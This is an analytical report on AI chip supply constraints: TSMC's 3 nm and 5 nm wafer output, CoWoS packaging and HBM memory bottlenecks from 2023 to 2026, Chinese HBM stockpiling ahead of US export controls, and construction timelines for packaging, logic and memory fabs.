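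## How fast did the output of leading-edge wafers grow?

TSMC's output of 5 nm and 3 nm wafers grew about 1.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while its packaging capacity roughly doubled. AI chip output could grow faster than wafer output because AI chips used only about a tenth of these wafers, and phones, PCs and other processors used most of the rest. In 2026 the main AI chips are moving to 3 nm lines, where phone chips already take up part of the capacity, so AI chip output has much less room to outgrow wafer output again.

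### Wafers per quarter

TSMC publishes the share of its wafer revenue that comes from each process generation, but not the number of wafers. Epoch AI therefore estimates the number by dividing the revenue by an assumed price per wafer, $20,000 for 3 nm and $17,500 for 5 nm. In the last quarter of 2025, revenue was $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers and $10.08 billion from 5 nm wafers, which gives about 400,000 and 576,000 wafers. The 5 nm counts include wafers made on the 4 nm processes that TSMC uses for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips.

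| Period | 3 nm wafers (thousands) | 5 nm wafers (thousands) | Total (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 72 | 347 | 419 |
| Q2 2024 | 139 | 370 | 509 |
| Q3 2024 | 201 | 363 | 564 |
| Q4 2024 | 300 | 453 | 753 |
| Q1 2025 | 244 | 442 | 686 |
| Q2 2025 | 302 | 533 | 835 |
| Q3 2025 | 332 | 617 | 949 |
| Q4 2025 | 400 | 576 | 976 |
| All of 2024 | 712 | 1,533 | 2,245 |
| All of 2025 | 1,278 | 2,168 | 3,446 |

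Full-year output grew 1.8-fold at 3 nm and 1.4-fold at 5 nm from 2024 to 2025. Combined output grew 2.3-fold between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, a ramp rate of 1.6. Most of that increase came in 2024, when output rose 80 percent between the first and last quarters, compared with 30 percent over the following year. The first quarter is usually slow for phone chips, so the rise within 2024 somewhat overstates the underlying growth.

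SemiAnalysis put TSMC's 3 nm shipments at 215,000, 285,000, 300,000 and 385,000 wafers in the four quarters of 2025. Epoch AI's counts are 4 to 13 percent higher in each quarter and 8 percent higher over the year. The gap is widest in the first quarter, so growth from the first quarter to the last is 1.8-fold in SemiAnalysis's figures and 1.6-fold in Epoch AI's. This comparison doesn't cover 5 nm, which made up nearly two-thirds of the wafers.

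### Why output grew faster than capacity

TSMC is expanding its combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity by 25 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. That is a threefold increase over five years. TSMC had earlier given a similar rate, over 25 percent a year, for 2020 to 2024, a period that began before ChatGPT, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Says Tripling 3nm Capacity This Year Still Not Enough* (2024). The Taipei Times (2024) specified that this earlier rate covered 3, 5 and 7 nm. The two rates cover different groups of processes, but they show no sign that the AI boom made TSMC expand its wafer capacity much faster than before.

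If capacity grew 25 percent in 2025 and output grew 53 percent, the share of capacity in use must have risen by nearly a quarter, for example from 75 to 92 percent.

Some of that rise is plausible. The 5 nm lines were running at under 70 percent of capacity in mid-2023, so filling them would raise their output by more than 43 percent without new machines. They were still filling in October 2024, when TSMC told investors that demand for AI chips was increasing the use of both its 3 nm and 5 nm capacity.

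TSMC was also ramping up its 3 nm process for the first time. It said in May 2024 that it had more than tripled 3 nm capacity in a year. Reports cited by Tom's Hardware put this capacity at around 60,000 wafers per month at the end of 2023, but Epoch AI's count implies output of only 24,000 a month in the first quarter of 2024, rising to 100,000 by the last quarter. Output lags behind capacity at first, then catches up, because a wafer spends months in the fab before TSMC can ship it and customers need time to bring new designs to a new process. The 3 nm process supplied less than a third of leading-edge wafers in 2024 but nearly half of the increase in 2025.

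The 25 percent rate is an average, so TSMC could have added much more than that in 2024 and less in other years.

Finally, Epoch AI assumes fixed wafer prices, which may overstate the growth in wafers. TSMC planned to raise prices by up to 10 percent in 2025, taking a 4 nm wafer from $18,000 to about $20,000, according to a Morgan Stanley note relayed in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #TSMC*. If all prices rose by the full 10 percent, the 2025 total would fall from 3.4 million wafers to 3.1 million, and growth from 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold. In May 2025 TSMC expected to ship 60 percent more 3 nm chips that year, according to the Taipei Times (2025), whereas Epoch AI's figure is 80 percent. A 10 percent price rise would reduce that figure to 63 percent, close to the forecast, but the gap may also exist because TSMC beat its forecast.

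A reasonable estimate is therefore that leading-edge wafer output grew 1.4-fold to 1.5-fold in 2025. TSMC can't repeat part of that growth once its lines are full.

### How AI chips doubled on a tenth of the wafers

The four largest American designers of AI chips used about 7 percent of the world's 5 nm and 3 nm wafers in 2024 and about 10 percent in 2025, or 12 percent by another Epoch AI estimate. At 7 and 10 percent of Epoch AI's worldwide totals of 2.5 million and 3.8 million wafers, their AI chips took roughly 180,000 wafers in 2024 and 380,000 in 2025.

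AI chip designers more than doubled their use of wafers while taking only about 15 percent of the increase in output. Even if output had not grown, supplying the additional 200,000 wafers would have left other customers with only about 9 percent fewer than they had in 2024.

More generally, if AI chips start with a share *s* of the wafers and total output grows by a factor *g*, the number of AI wafers can grow by at most a factor of *g*/*s*, at which point AI chips use every wafer. With *s* at 7 percent and *g* at 1.5, the limit for 2025 was more than twentyfold. Growth close to that limit was impossible in practice because phone makers also had contracts for wafers, but the number of AI wafers could easily double.

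In May 2026, TSMC projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or about 1.8-fold a year (The Star, *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030*, 2026). A year earlier, it had expected its AI chip shipments to grow 12-fold from 2021 to 2025, or about 1.9-fold a year. At 25 percent a year, combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity grows only 2.4-fold in four years, so most of an 11-fold rise would have to come from AI accelerators taking a larger share of that capacity.

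The figure of 11 is broadly in line with the estimated growth of CoWoS packaging, which is 13-fold to 16-fold from 2022 to 2026 if capacity in 2022 was 8,000 wafers per month. It is harder to reconcile with the yearly growth of AI chips. Nvidia and Google together sold 2.6 times as many chips in 2024 as in 2023, and the number of AI wafers grew about 2.2-fold in 2025. If wafers grew as fast as chips in 2024, they grew 5.6-fold over the two years, which leaves only about a doubling for 2023 and 2026 combined. Either designers added few wafers in 2023, when Nvidia was still recovering from the slump of 2022, or TSMC's projection for 2026 is too low. The projection is also for demand, so TSMC's output will grow less if it can't fill every order.

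### The move to 3 nm

Until 2025, Nvidia had little need to compete with Apple for wafers, because Apple had moved its newest phone and laptop chips to 3 nm while Nvidia stayed on 5 nm. Epoch AI thinks Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers combined.

That separation is ending in 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), lists Nvidia's Rubin, Google's seventh-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium3 as the AI chips arriving on 3 nm. AMD had already moved its MI350 to 3 nm. The central processors and network switches that Nvidia sells alongside Rubin also use 3 nm. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI products will take just under 60 percent of 3 nm output in 2026.

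TSMC traditionally did not add capacity to a process generation once it had reached its target. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei announced an exception for 3 nm, but the first of the new fabs, in Tainan, is not due to start volume production until the first half of 2027. Fabs in Arizona and Japan are due to follow in the second half of 2027 and in 2028. By October, Wei had added another Tainan fab for the first half of 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

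For now, TSMC is converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm. Tom's Hardware reports that 3 nm production reuses 85 to 90 percent of the tools for 5 nm, and that much of the capacity for both is at Fab 18 in Tainan. TSMC also shares capacity among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. Chiam and colleagues expect the 3 nm lines to run above 100 percent of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC is moving some process steps to other fabs.

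Judging by revenue, these measures seem to have had a large effect. TSMC's total revenue rose from $35.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $46.7 billion in the third. Over the same period, 3 nm chips rose from 25 to 33 percent of wafer revenue and 5 nm chips fell from 36 to 28 percent, according to TSMC's April call and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, 3 nm revenue grew by about 70 percent while 5 nm revenue hardly changed. An unknown part of the 3 nm growth came from higher prices.

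Converting lines to 3 nm helps designers who need 3 nm wafers, but it doesn't increase the total number of leading-edge wafers and may reduce it, since a 3 nm wafer generally needs more processing. It also removes lines that could have made more Blackwell chips.

### Adding 2 nm capacity

TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in the last quarter of 2025. TrendForce reported 30,000 to 40,000 wafers per month at the end of that year and expected nearly 100,000 by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates around 90,000 from TSMC's statement that first-year capacity at 2 nm will be 45 percent higher than at 3 nm. First-year capacity at 3 nm was reportedly 60,000, and 45 percent more is 87,000.

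After that, TSMC plans to increase capacity for 2 nm and its successor A16 by 70 percent a year until 2028. Wei said in October 2026 that the 2 nm family's full-year capacity would more than double in 2027. The two statements are roughly consistent. If monthly capacity rises evenly from 35,000 to 95,000 during 2026 and then by 70 percent during 2027, the average for 2027 is almost double the average for 2026.

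The table combines the 2 nm plans with growth of 25 percent a year at 3 nm and 5 nm. It uses Epoch AI's figure for output in the last quarter of 2025 as a stand-in for 3 nm and 5 nm capacity at the end of that year.

| Thousands of wafers per month | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm and 5 nm | 325 | 407 | 508 |
| 2 nm and A16 | 35 | 95 | 162 |
| Total | 360 | 502 | 670 |
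| Growth over the year | – | 1.4× | 1.3× |

Even a very fast ramp at 2 nm raises total leading-edge capacity by only 30 to 40 percent a year, because 2 nm starts from a small base. If 3 nm and 5 nm capacity stays level until the new fabs open, the total rises by less than 20 percent in 2026.

### What the next jump in demand would meet

If demand jumped in 2026 or 2027, the 3 nm lines would already be full, with AI as their largest user, whereas in 2023 there were idle 5 nm lines. If AI's starting share is 60 percent and total output grows by 25 percent, the ceiling *g*/*s* falls to about 2.1. Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share to reach 86 percent in 2027, which would lower the ceiling to about 1.5.

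Phone chips are the main remaining use of leading-edge wafers that could be diverted to AI. Chiam and colleagues expect phone makers to use 437,000 3 nm wafers in 2026, and see signs that rising memory prices will reduce phone sales. They calculate that giving a quarter of those wafers to AI would allow about 0.7 million more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUs, provided there is enough memory and packaging. The Rubin figure looks low, because it implies six or seven chips per wafer, whereas a wafer with 32 to 54 good dies should yield 16 to 27 chips with two dies each. The calculation may also include the wafers needed for the processors and switches that accompany each Rubin.

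Some phone makers are moving to 2 nm, which frees 3 nm wafers for AI. But AI chip designers want 2 nm wafers too, and SemiAnalysis projects that Apple's share of TSMC's newest process will fall from nearly 100 percent at 3 nm to less than half at 2 nm. Phone makers would therefore have fewer 2 nm wafers to free for AI than they had at 3 nm.

AI chip designers can take over other customers' wafers only once. After that, the number of AI wafers can grow no faster than total leading-edge capacity. On TSMC's current plans, that limits growth to roughly 30% to 40% a year, compared with the doubling in 2025. Computing power could still grow faster if new chips provide more of it per wafer.

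## Which stage held supply back, and when?

CoWoS packaging was the main limit on AI chip output from 2023 until at least early 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably became the main limit in the second half of 2025. Leading-edge wafers were never the main limit in those three years, but by the autumn of 2026, packaging, HBM and wafers were all in short supply.

### How Epoch AI tests for a bottleneck

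Epoch AI estimates how much of each input Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in a quarter, then divides it by the total supply. If the four designers used nearly everything, they probably could not have built more chips without more of that input. For packaging, the calculation is

share = *N* / (*p* × *y* × *C*)

where *N* is the number of good chips from packages that TSMC started in the quarter, *p* the packages per wafer, *y* the share that survive assembly, and *C* the number of wafers TSMC could package. For example, Epoch AI assumes that capacity rose in a straight line from about 39,000 wafers per month to 66,000 during 2025. That gives about 191,000 wafers for the last quarter, of which the four designers used about 161,000, or 84 percent.

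| Quarter | Share of CoWoS packaging | Share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q1–Q3 2024 | – | 64–68% |
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q2 2025 | 83% | about 80% (implied by the annual total) |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging lines were busy throughout 2024, since Nvidia, AMD and Google alone used 82 percent of that year's packaging supply, by Epoch AI's estimates. The four designers' share of 5 nm and 3 nm wafers was far lower, about 7 percent in 2024 and 10 percent in 2025.

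Epoch AI calculates the four designers' share of packaging by dividing by capacity, so idle lines would lower it. For memory and wafers, it divides by an estimate based on sales, which leaves out idle lines. If the four designers were the only customers for HBM, their share would be 100 percent even during a glut.

A high memory share therefore needs support from other evidence, which is plentiful for late 2025. SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year. In December, a Reuters report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described an acute global shortage of almost every type of memory, including HBM. According to Epoch AI, major customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and their lithography machines.

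### The evidence for 2023

Epoch AI's series begins in 2024. Unfinished parts pile up in front of a bottleneck, so the best clue for 2023 is where they accumulated. In mid-2023, Nvidia's computing wafers were sitting in TSMC's die bank, waiting to be packaged, and SemiAnalysis called CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, "the real bottleneck".

TSMC's Wei in July and Liu in September also said packaging was holding supply back. TSMC made both the wafers and the packages, so it had little to gain by blaming the wrong stage. Nvidia's May statement about extra supply is less useful because Nvidia did not distinguish between the stages.

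It is harder to tell how close memory came to limiting supply. SemiAnalysis said high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was also in short supply. If TSMC had suddenly doubled its packaging capacity in 2023, Nvidia might soon have run out of HBM.

### Why a low share doesn't prove there was slack

Other customers used most of the leading-edge wafers, so the four designers' low share did not mean that production lines were idle. Epoch AI calls wafers a "softer constraint" because AI chip designers could outbid those customers, whereas getting more packaging or memory required new capacity.

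It is less clear whether memory held supply back in 2024. Epoch AI considers the four designers' share of 64 to 68 percent too low for memory to have fully limited supply. But by August 2024, SK Hynix had sold all its HBM for that year and almost all for 2025, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*. ChinaTalk's *Export Controls and HBM* reports that Micron had also sold out until late 2025.

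Both can be true because one generation of HBM can't replace another. Chinese companies mostly bought HBM2E, which is two generations behind the HBM3E in Nvidia's H200. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memory makers sell 65 stacks of HBM3E and 35 of HBM2E. If American designers need HBM3E and buy all 65 stacks, they have only 65 percent of the total but can't get any more that they can use. Memory may therefore have limited some designers in 2024, even though packaging looks tighter in the totals.

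### Chinese stockpiling in December 2024

New American controls on HBM exports to China took effect on 2 December 2024. Companies had until 31 December to comply with most of the provisions, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), a notice from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. These were the first country-wide restrictions on selling advanced HBM to China, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

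Chinese companies had expected the controls and been buying more HBM since early 2024. In the first half of that year, they accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue, according to one Reuters source. The SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung then shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, more than half of the estimated 13 million foreign stacks China obtained in total.

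These shipments account for much of the HBM that Epoch AI could not assign to the four American designers. If most were 16-gigabyte HBM2E stacks costing $12 to $15 per gigabyte, they were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or about half to two-thirds of the $2.65 billion that Epoch AI left unassigned in the quarter's $7.5 billion HBM market. Without the stockpiling, the four designers' share of that market would have been about 80 percent instead of 64 percent.

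In the next quarter the unassigned amount fell to $940 million, and the four designers' share jumped to 85 percent, although their purchases grew by only about 15 percent. If total HBM sales had stayed at $7.5 billion, the share would have reached only 74 percent, so roughly half of the jump came from other buyers purchasing less. The change in share therefore exaggerates how much scarcer HBM became for American designers.

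The dollar value of the stockpile is uncertain, partly because accounts differ on which memory the rule covered. Patel and colleagues write that it covered only memory more advanced than HBM2E, while the law firm Covington (2024) writes that it covered all HBM stacks then in production. If HBM2E was exempt, Chinese buyers had less reason to rush for it, and more of the stacks may have been newer and more expensive. But CSIS notes that the rule also restricted older HBM for certain uses and buyers, so some companies would have had reason to stockpile HBM2E under either reading. Samsung probably also shipped some stacks from inventory, so December's sales probably overstate how much memory it could make in a month.

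The controls then created a separate memory bottleneck in China. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, although they thought SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could make enough computing dies for almost 1.5 million. They estimated that CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, would produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Epoch AI also identifies HBM as the key bottleneck in Huawei's production.

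### How much single quarters depend on assumptions

TSMC packages a chip about eight weeks before it is sold, so Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the packaging for each quarter's sales to the previous quarter. It must also guess when TSMC packaged chips that Nvidia never sold. Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s left over when the American government restricted their sale to China in April 2025. Epoch AI's assumptions imply that TSMC packaged about half of them in the last quarter of 2024 and half in the first quarter of 2025.

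If an H20 takes up as much of a wafer as an H100, 650,000 of them need about 23,000 packaging wafers, almost a tenth of the supply in each of the two quarters. If TSMC packaged them all one quarter earlier than Epoch AI assumes, the share for late 2024 would hardly change, but the share for early 2025 would fall from 99 to about 90 percent. Packaging would still look tight, but less so.

The apparent easing in the second quarter of 2025 also depends on Epoch AI's assumption that packaging capacity kept rising in a straight line. Its figures imply that the four designers used about 129,000 packaging wafers in the first quarter and 125,000 in the second, so the share of capacity they used fell from 99 to 83 percent almost entirely because of the assumed growth. If capacity had stayed at its March level until the end of June, the second-quarter share would have been 91 percent.

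Other evidence on packaging in 2025 is mixed. Epoch AI cites industry reports that CoWoS-S inventory built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L, which Nvidia needed for Blackwell, remained in short supply. It also notes that Wei repeatedly said CoWoS was "sold out through 2025 and into 2026". The shortage probably eased first for older chips, and may not have eased for Blackwell at all.

The 97 percent memory share for the last quarter of 2025 depends on how Epoch AI interprets Nvidia's inventory. Epoch AI counts memory as used when Nvidia buys it, even if Nvidia hasn't yet put it in a chip. On Epoch AI's central assumptions, Nvidia's unused HBM was worth about $1.4 billion, and purchases for that stock account for about 9 of the 97 percentage points. The inventory figures date from late January 2026, so they include some parts that Nvidia bought after the quarter ended.

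The evidence favours memory as the bottleneck in late 2025, though less clearly than it favours packaging in 2023. Suppliers' order books were sold out, and the $1.4 billion of memory Nvidia held was less than two weeks of world HBM sales at the time, so it may have been ordinary working stock. If Nvidia did have memory to spare, packaging might still have been the tighter stage, as the die bank suggested it was in 2023.

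### The unassigned remainder

The supply that Epoch AI doesn't assign to the four designers may have gone to companies it doesn't track, such as Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and Huawei. It may also include unused capacity, parts held by intermediaries, and errors in the estimates. For example, JP Morgan attributes 96,000 packaging wafers in 2025 to Broadcom, while Epoch AI attributes 81,000 to the Google chips that Broadcom supplies. The difference is about 2 percent of the year's packaging supply. It could come from chips for another customer, such as Meta, or from an error in either estimate.

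Estimates of the supply left after the four designers' use are more reliable for a full year than for a quarter. Epoch AI ran its model 10,000 times with varied inputs. For 2025 as a whole, the designers' estimated use exceeded packaging supply in almost none of the runs and memory supply in about 5 percent. The four designers therefore probably didn't use all of either, but the model can't show how much of the remaining packaging capacity was idle. TrendForce's estimates of the same designers' shares of memory in 2025 add up to 95 percent, compared with 90 percent for Epoch AI's.

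Epoch AI's pages also give different shares for the same inputs. Its *Methodology* puts the 2025 shares at 10 percent for wafers and 87 percent for CoWoS. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* gives about 11 percent for wafers in both 2024 and 2025. A separate analysis of 2025 gives about 12 percent for wafers and over 90 percent for CoWoS.

The *Methodology* and the separate analysis differ mostly because they use different supply figures. The separate analysis compares chips for 2025 with supply in the earlier months when manufacturers made their parts. Supply was smaller then, at 3.2 million to 3.5 million computing wafers instead of 3.8 million, and 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS packaging wafers instead of 644,000. Dividing the *Methodology*'s estimates of use by these smaller figures gives shares of supply used of 11 to 12 percent for computing wafers and 90 to 97 percent for CoWoS.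 Packaging and memory look much tighter than computing wafers with either set of figures.

### Why the bottleneck moved

Expanding the stage that limits supply raises output only until another input runs short. But in 2025, the bottleneck probably moved as much because Nvidia's chips changed as because the supply of packaging grew faster than that of memory.

Packaging supply grew about 1.7-fold between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. HBM sales grew only 1.5-fold, but the Chinese stockpiling had inflated the starting figure. Excluding those purchases, sales grew 1.8-fold to 1.9-fold in dollars. Even allowing for higher prices, the supply of memory for American designers grew about as fast as packaging supply.

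The table shows how much memory a full packaging wafer of each Nvidia chip needs. It uses the earlier estimates of 29 Hopper or 16 Blackwell packages per wafer, before losses.

| Chip | Packages per wafer | Memory per chip (GB) | Memory per packaging wafer (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 29 | 80 | 2,320 |
| H200 | 29 | 141 | 4,090 |
| B200 | 16 | 192 | 3,070 |
| B300 | 16 | 288 | 4,610 |

When Nvidia moved from the H200 to the B200 around the end of 2024, the memory it needed for each packaging wafer fell by a quarter, which put more pressure on packaging relative to memory. The B300, which made up most of the AI chips Nvidia sold by the end of 2025, then raised memory use per packaging wafer by half. Even if no factory had expanded, this switch would have pushed the shortage towards memory. Google's seventh-generation TPU also used more memory than its predecessors.

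### Several shortages at once in 2026

Memory was still in short supply in 2026. In late October, SK Hynix said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, counting orders still under negotiation as well as signed contracts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). SK Hynix (2026) attributed the shortage to how difficult the newest manufacturing processes are and how long plants take to build.

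SK Hynix also said that customers wanted more than twice as much memory as it could supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of the earnings call. Such requests can overstate demand, because a worried customer may ask several suppliers for the same memory.

Changes to the chips themselves are stronger evidence. SK Hynix said some customers were replacing stacks of twelve memory dies with stacks of eight so that they could build more AI chips from a limited supply of memory. 96 dies make eight taller stacks or twelve shorter ones. If each chip needs the same number of stacks, the shorter stacks allow 50 percent more chips, each with a third less memory. Designers would have little reason to accept less memory per chip if memory were easy to buy.

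Wafers had also become a hard constraint. In June, *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) reported that TSMC's 3 nm output had reached up to 175,000 wafers a month but still fell short of demand. Epoch AI's estimate for the last quarter of 2025 was about 133,000 a month, which would mean output had risen by roughly a third. In mid-September, 3 nm and 2 nm wafers and CoWoS packaging were all in short supply (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

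*TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the packaging and wafer shortages had pushed some orders to other chipmakers and to outside assembly and testing companies. GlobalFoundries agreed in October to make interposers for TSMC but doesn't expect to ramp up production until the first half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC was reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20 percent but had not confirmed this.

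Testing became another possible bottleneck. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Rubin could take up to seven times as long to test as a Hopper chip. Rubin has two large computing dies, so testing could take up to 3.5 times as long per die. Epoch AI's three inputs don't include testing, so its shares could not show a testing shortage.

Equipment, which affects how fast every stage can expand, was also scarce. Delivery times for chipmaking tools, previously three to six months, had reportedly lengthened to as long as eight months. TSMC usually bargains for discounts or extra features, but in 2026 it reportedly placed orders at existing prices to get the tools on time.

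A shortage at one stage can also slow investment at another. TSMC said it considers memory shortages, packaging limits and delays in building data centres when it plans new capacity, according to ServerNews, a Russian site that relayed a report by The Register. TSMC's customers would gain little from extra computing dies that had to sit in storage until memory was available.

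## How long does it take to build a packaging plant, a wafer fab or a memory fab?

A new packaging plant takes about two years from groundbreaking to volume production, judging by TSMC's site at Chiayi. TSMC expected to get another packaging plant running in about 16 months by converting a factory it bought in August 2024. The wafer and memory fabs described below took, or should take, between two and three and a half years. No plant in this section that broke ground after ChatGPT's release reached volume production before 2026. The growth of 2023 to 2025 therefore probably came mostly from buildings that already existed or were under construction when ChatGPT was released.

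### From site to full output

A chipmaker starts by choosing a site and applying for permits. Permits for a large fab in the United States can take 12 to 18 months, according to a 2017 report by the president's science advisers, cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Builders then put up the shell, or outer structure, and fit it out with a cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. SK Hynix's site at Yongin in South Korea moved from structural work to fitting-out around mid-2026, according to Cleanroom Technology's *SK Hynix Yongin fab enters cleanroom fit-out*. The company plans to open the first cleanroom in February 2027, so fitting it out should take roughly eight months.

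Next, the chipmaker installs the production machines, or tools. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that builds fabs, said in a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest that a large modern fab has about 2,000 tools, each with an average of 50 connections to process and utility lines. Engineers run test wafers until the whole line works reliably. Output then ramps up as more tools arrive and yields improve. A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, according to TSMC (2026).

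*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) examined about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. Taiwan's average was 610 days in the 1990s, 703 in the 2000s and 642 in the 2010s, so construction there got no faster despite decades of practice. American fabs averaged 918 days in the 2010s. These figures leave out the time spent on permits and design, and they don't cover extensions to existing sites, which TSMC often builds.

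Blaschitz gives 38 months for an American fab, including permits and design, and about 20 for one very large fab in Taiwan. He attributes much of the gap to the experience of Taiwan's builders and suppliers. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* says few builders in the United States have worked on a large fab because the country had gone more than 20 years without such projects.

### Dates of actual projects

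The table counts from each project's earliest firm date, which may be a decision to invest, a purchase or the start of construction. Totals that start from a decision can look longer for that reason alone.

| Project | Start | First tools | Volume production | Months to first tools | Months from tools to production | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhunan, packaging | 2020 (construction) | Second half of 2021 (plan) | June 2023 (opening) | 7–23 | 18–23 | 30–41 |
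| Chiayi, packaging | May 2024 (construction) | About November 2025 | June 2026 | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Former Innolux factory, packaging | August 2024 (purchase) | April 2025 (plan) | End of 2025 (plan, small-scale) | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Fab 18 phase 1, 5 nm logic | January 2018 (construction) | Early 2019 (plan) | Early 2020 (plan) | 12–14 | about 12 | about 25 |
| Kaohsiung phase 1, 2 nm logic | August 2022 (construction) | November 2024 | Q4 2025 | 27 | 11–13 | 38–40 |
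| M15X, memory | April 2024 (decision and construction) | October 2025 | Q3 2026 (plan) | 18 | 9–11 | 27–29 |
| Yongin, memory | July 2024 (decision) | February 2027 (plan) | October 2027 (plan) | 31 | 8 | 39 |

At Chiayi, Kaohsiung, M15X and Yongin, preparing the building takes longer than getting from the first tools to volume production. Preparing the building is not clearly faster for packaging, since the Chiayi packaging plant and the M15X memory fab both needed 18 months. Packaging is faster after that, taking 7 months from first tools to production at Chiayi, compared with 8 to 11 months for memory and 11 to 13 for logic.

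A fab's building also costs less than its tools. VerWey puts the shell at 20 to 40 percent of the total investment. SK Hynix budgeted 5.3 trillion won for constructing M15X, out of more than 20 trillion won for the whole project, according to TechPowerUp's report on the company's announcement. A company that wants to be able to expand quickly can therefore build the shell early and buy the tools later.

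TSMC began building its Zhunan packaging plant in 2020 (TSMC, 2023), and DigiTimes relayed a report that tools would start arriving in the second half of 2021. When CoWoS orders surged in 2023, TSMC therefore had a nearly finished building with more cleanroom space than all its other packaging plants combined. It needed the space because its older CoWoS site at Longtan was running out, according to TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC's Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023).

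At its existing plant in Taichung, TSMC first expanded the second half of the CoWoS process, mounting interposers on substrates, and planned to add the first half in 2024. Extensions followed at both Zhunan and Taichung. The second Zhunan building received its occupancy permit in December 2024, and TSMC expected the Taichung extension to start operating in the first half of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024).

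Work on a new site can fall behind schedule, as it did at TSMC's packaging site in Chiayi. TSMC reportedly moved the arrival of the first tools forward from the end of 2025 to August (TrendForce, *TSMC Reportedly Speeds Up AP7 and AP8 Build-Outs, Targets Doubling SoIC Capacity*, 2025). Two safety incidents then halted work, and suppliers received notices moving the date to the fourth quarter. Archaeological remains also delayed one building, so a neighbouring one overtook it. TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025) reported in early December that tool installation in the neighbouring building had recently begun.

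Reports differ on how many of TSMC's Chiayi plants are now in production. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* says two started mass production in June 2026. Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* describes one in production and another getting ready. The second account fits better with TrendForce's December report, which forecast mass production in the delayed building for 2027. According to the same report, the building that got its tools first packages chips for Apple using a method other than CoWoS, so it relieves the CoWoS shortage only indirectly, if at all.

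**Logic.** TSMC started building its first Kaohsiung fab in 2022 (Taiwan News), apparently in August (TechPowerUp, *News Posts matching #CoWoS*). Tools began arriving on 26 November 2024, six months early according to the city's mayor (Taipei Times). TSMC says volume production at 2 nm began in the last quarter of 2025 but doesn't give separate dates for its two sites, so Kaohsiung may have started slightly later than the table shows.

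The 27 months before the first tools arrived are probably longer than such a building needs, because TSMC had little use for 2 nm tools until the process was nearly ready. For Fab 18 in Tainan, TSMC (2018) planned to bring in the first tools little more than a year after groundbreaking and to reach volume production a year after that.

TSMC's first Arizona fab fell a year behind its original target, according to TrendForce. The second fab's building was complete by April 2026, but TSMC doesn't expect volume production there until the second half of 2027. That schedule allows at least 15 months for installing tools, testing and starting to ramp up production.

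**Memory.** SK Hynix brought the first tools into M15X in October 2025, 18 months after approving the project and about a month before it had planned to finish construction. The company cited two years of construction, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "M15X Opens Ahead of Schedule"* (2025). It may have rounded up or included earlier work on the site.

SK Hynix planned to start processing wafers at its M15X fab in February 2026, according to PC Gamer's *To meet 'tremendous and humongous demand' from AI customers*. HBM takes over two quarters to make, so the first finished stacks could not come out before about August. That delay is almost as long as the wait for tools used to be.

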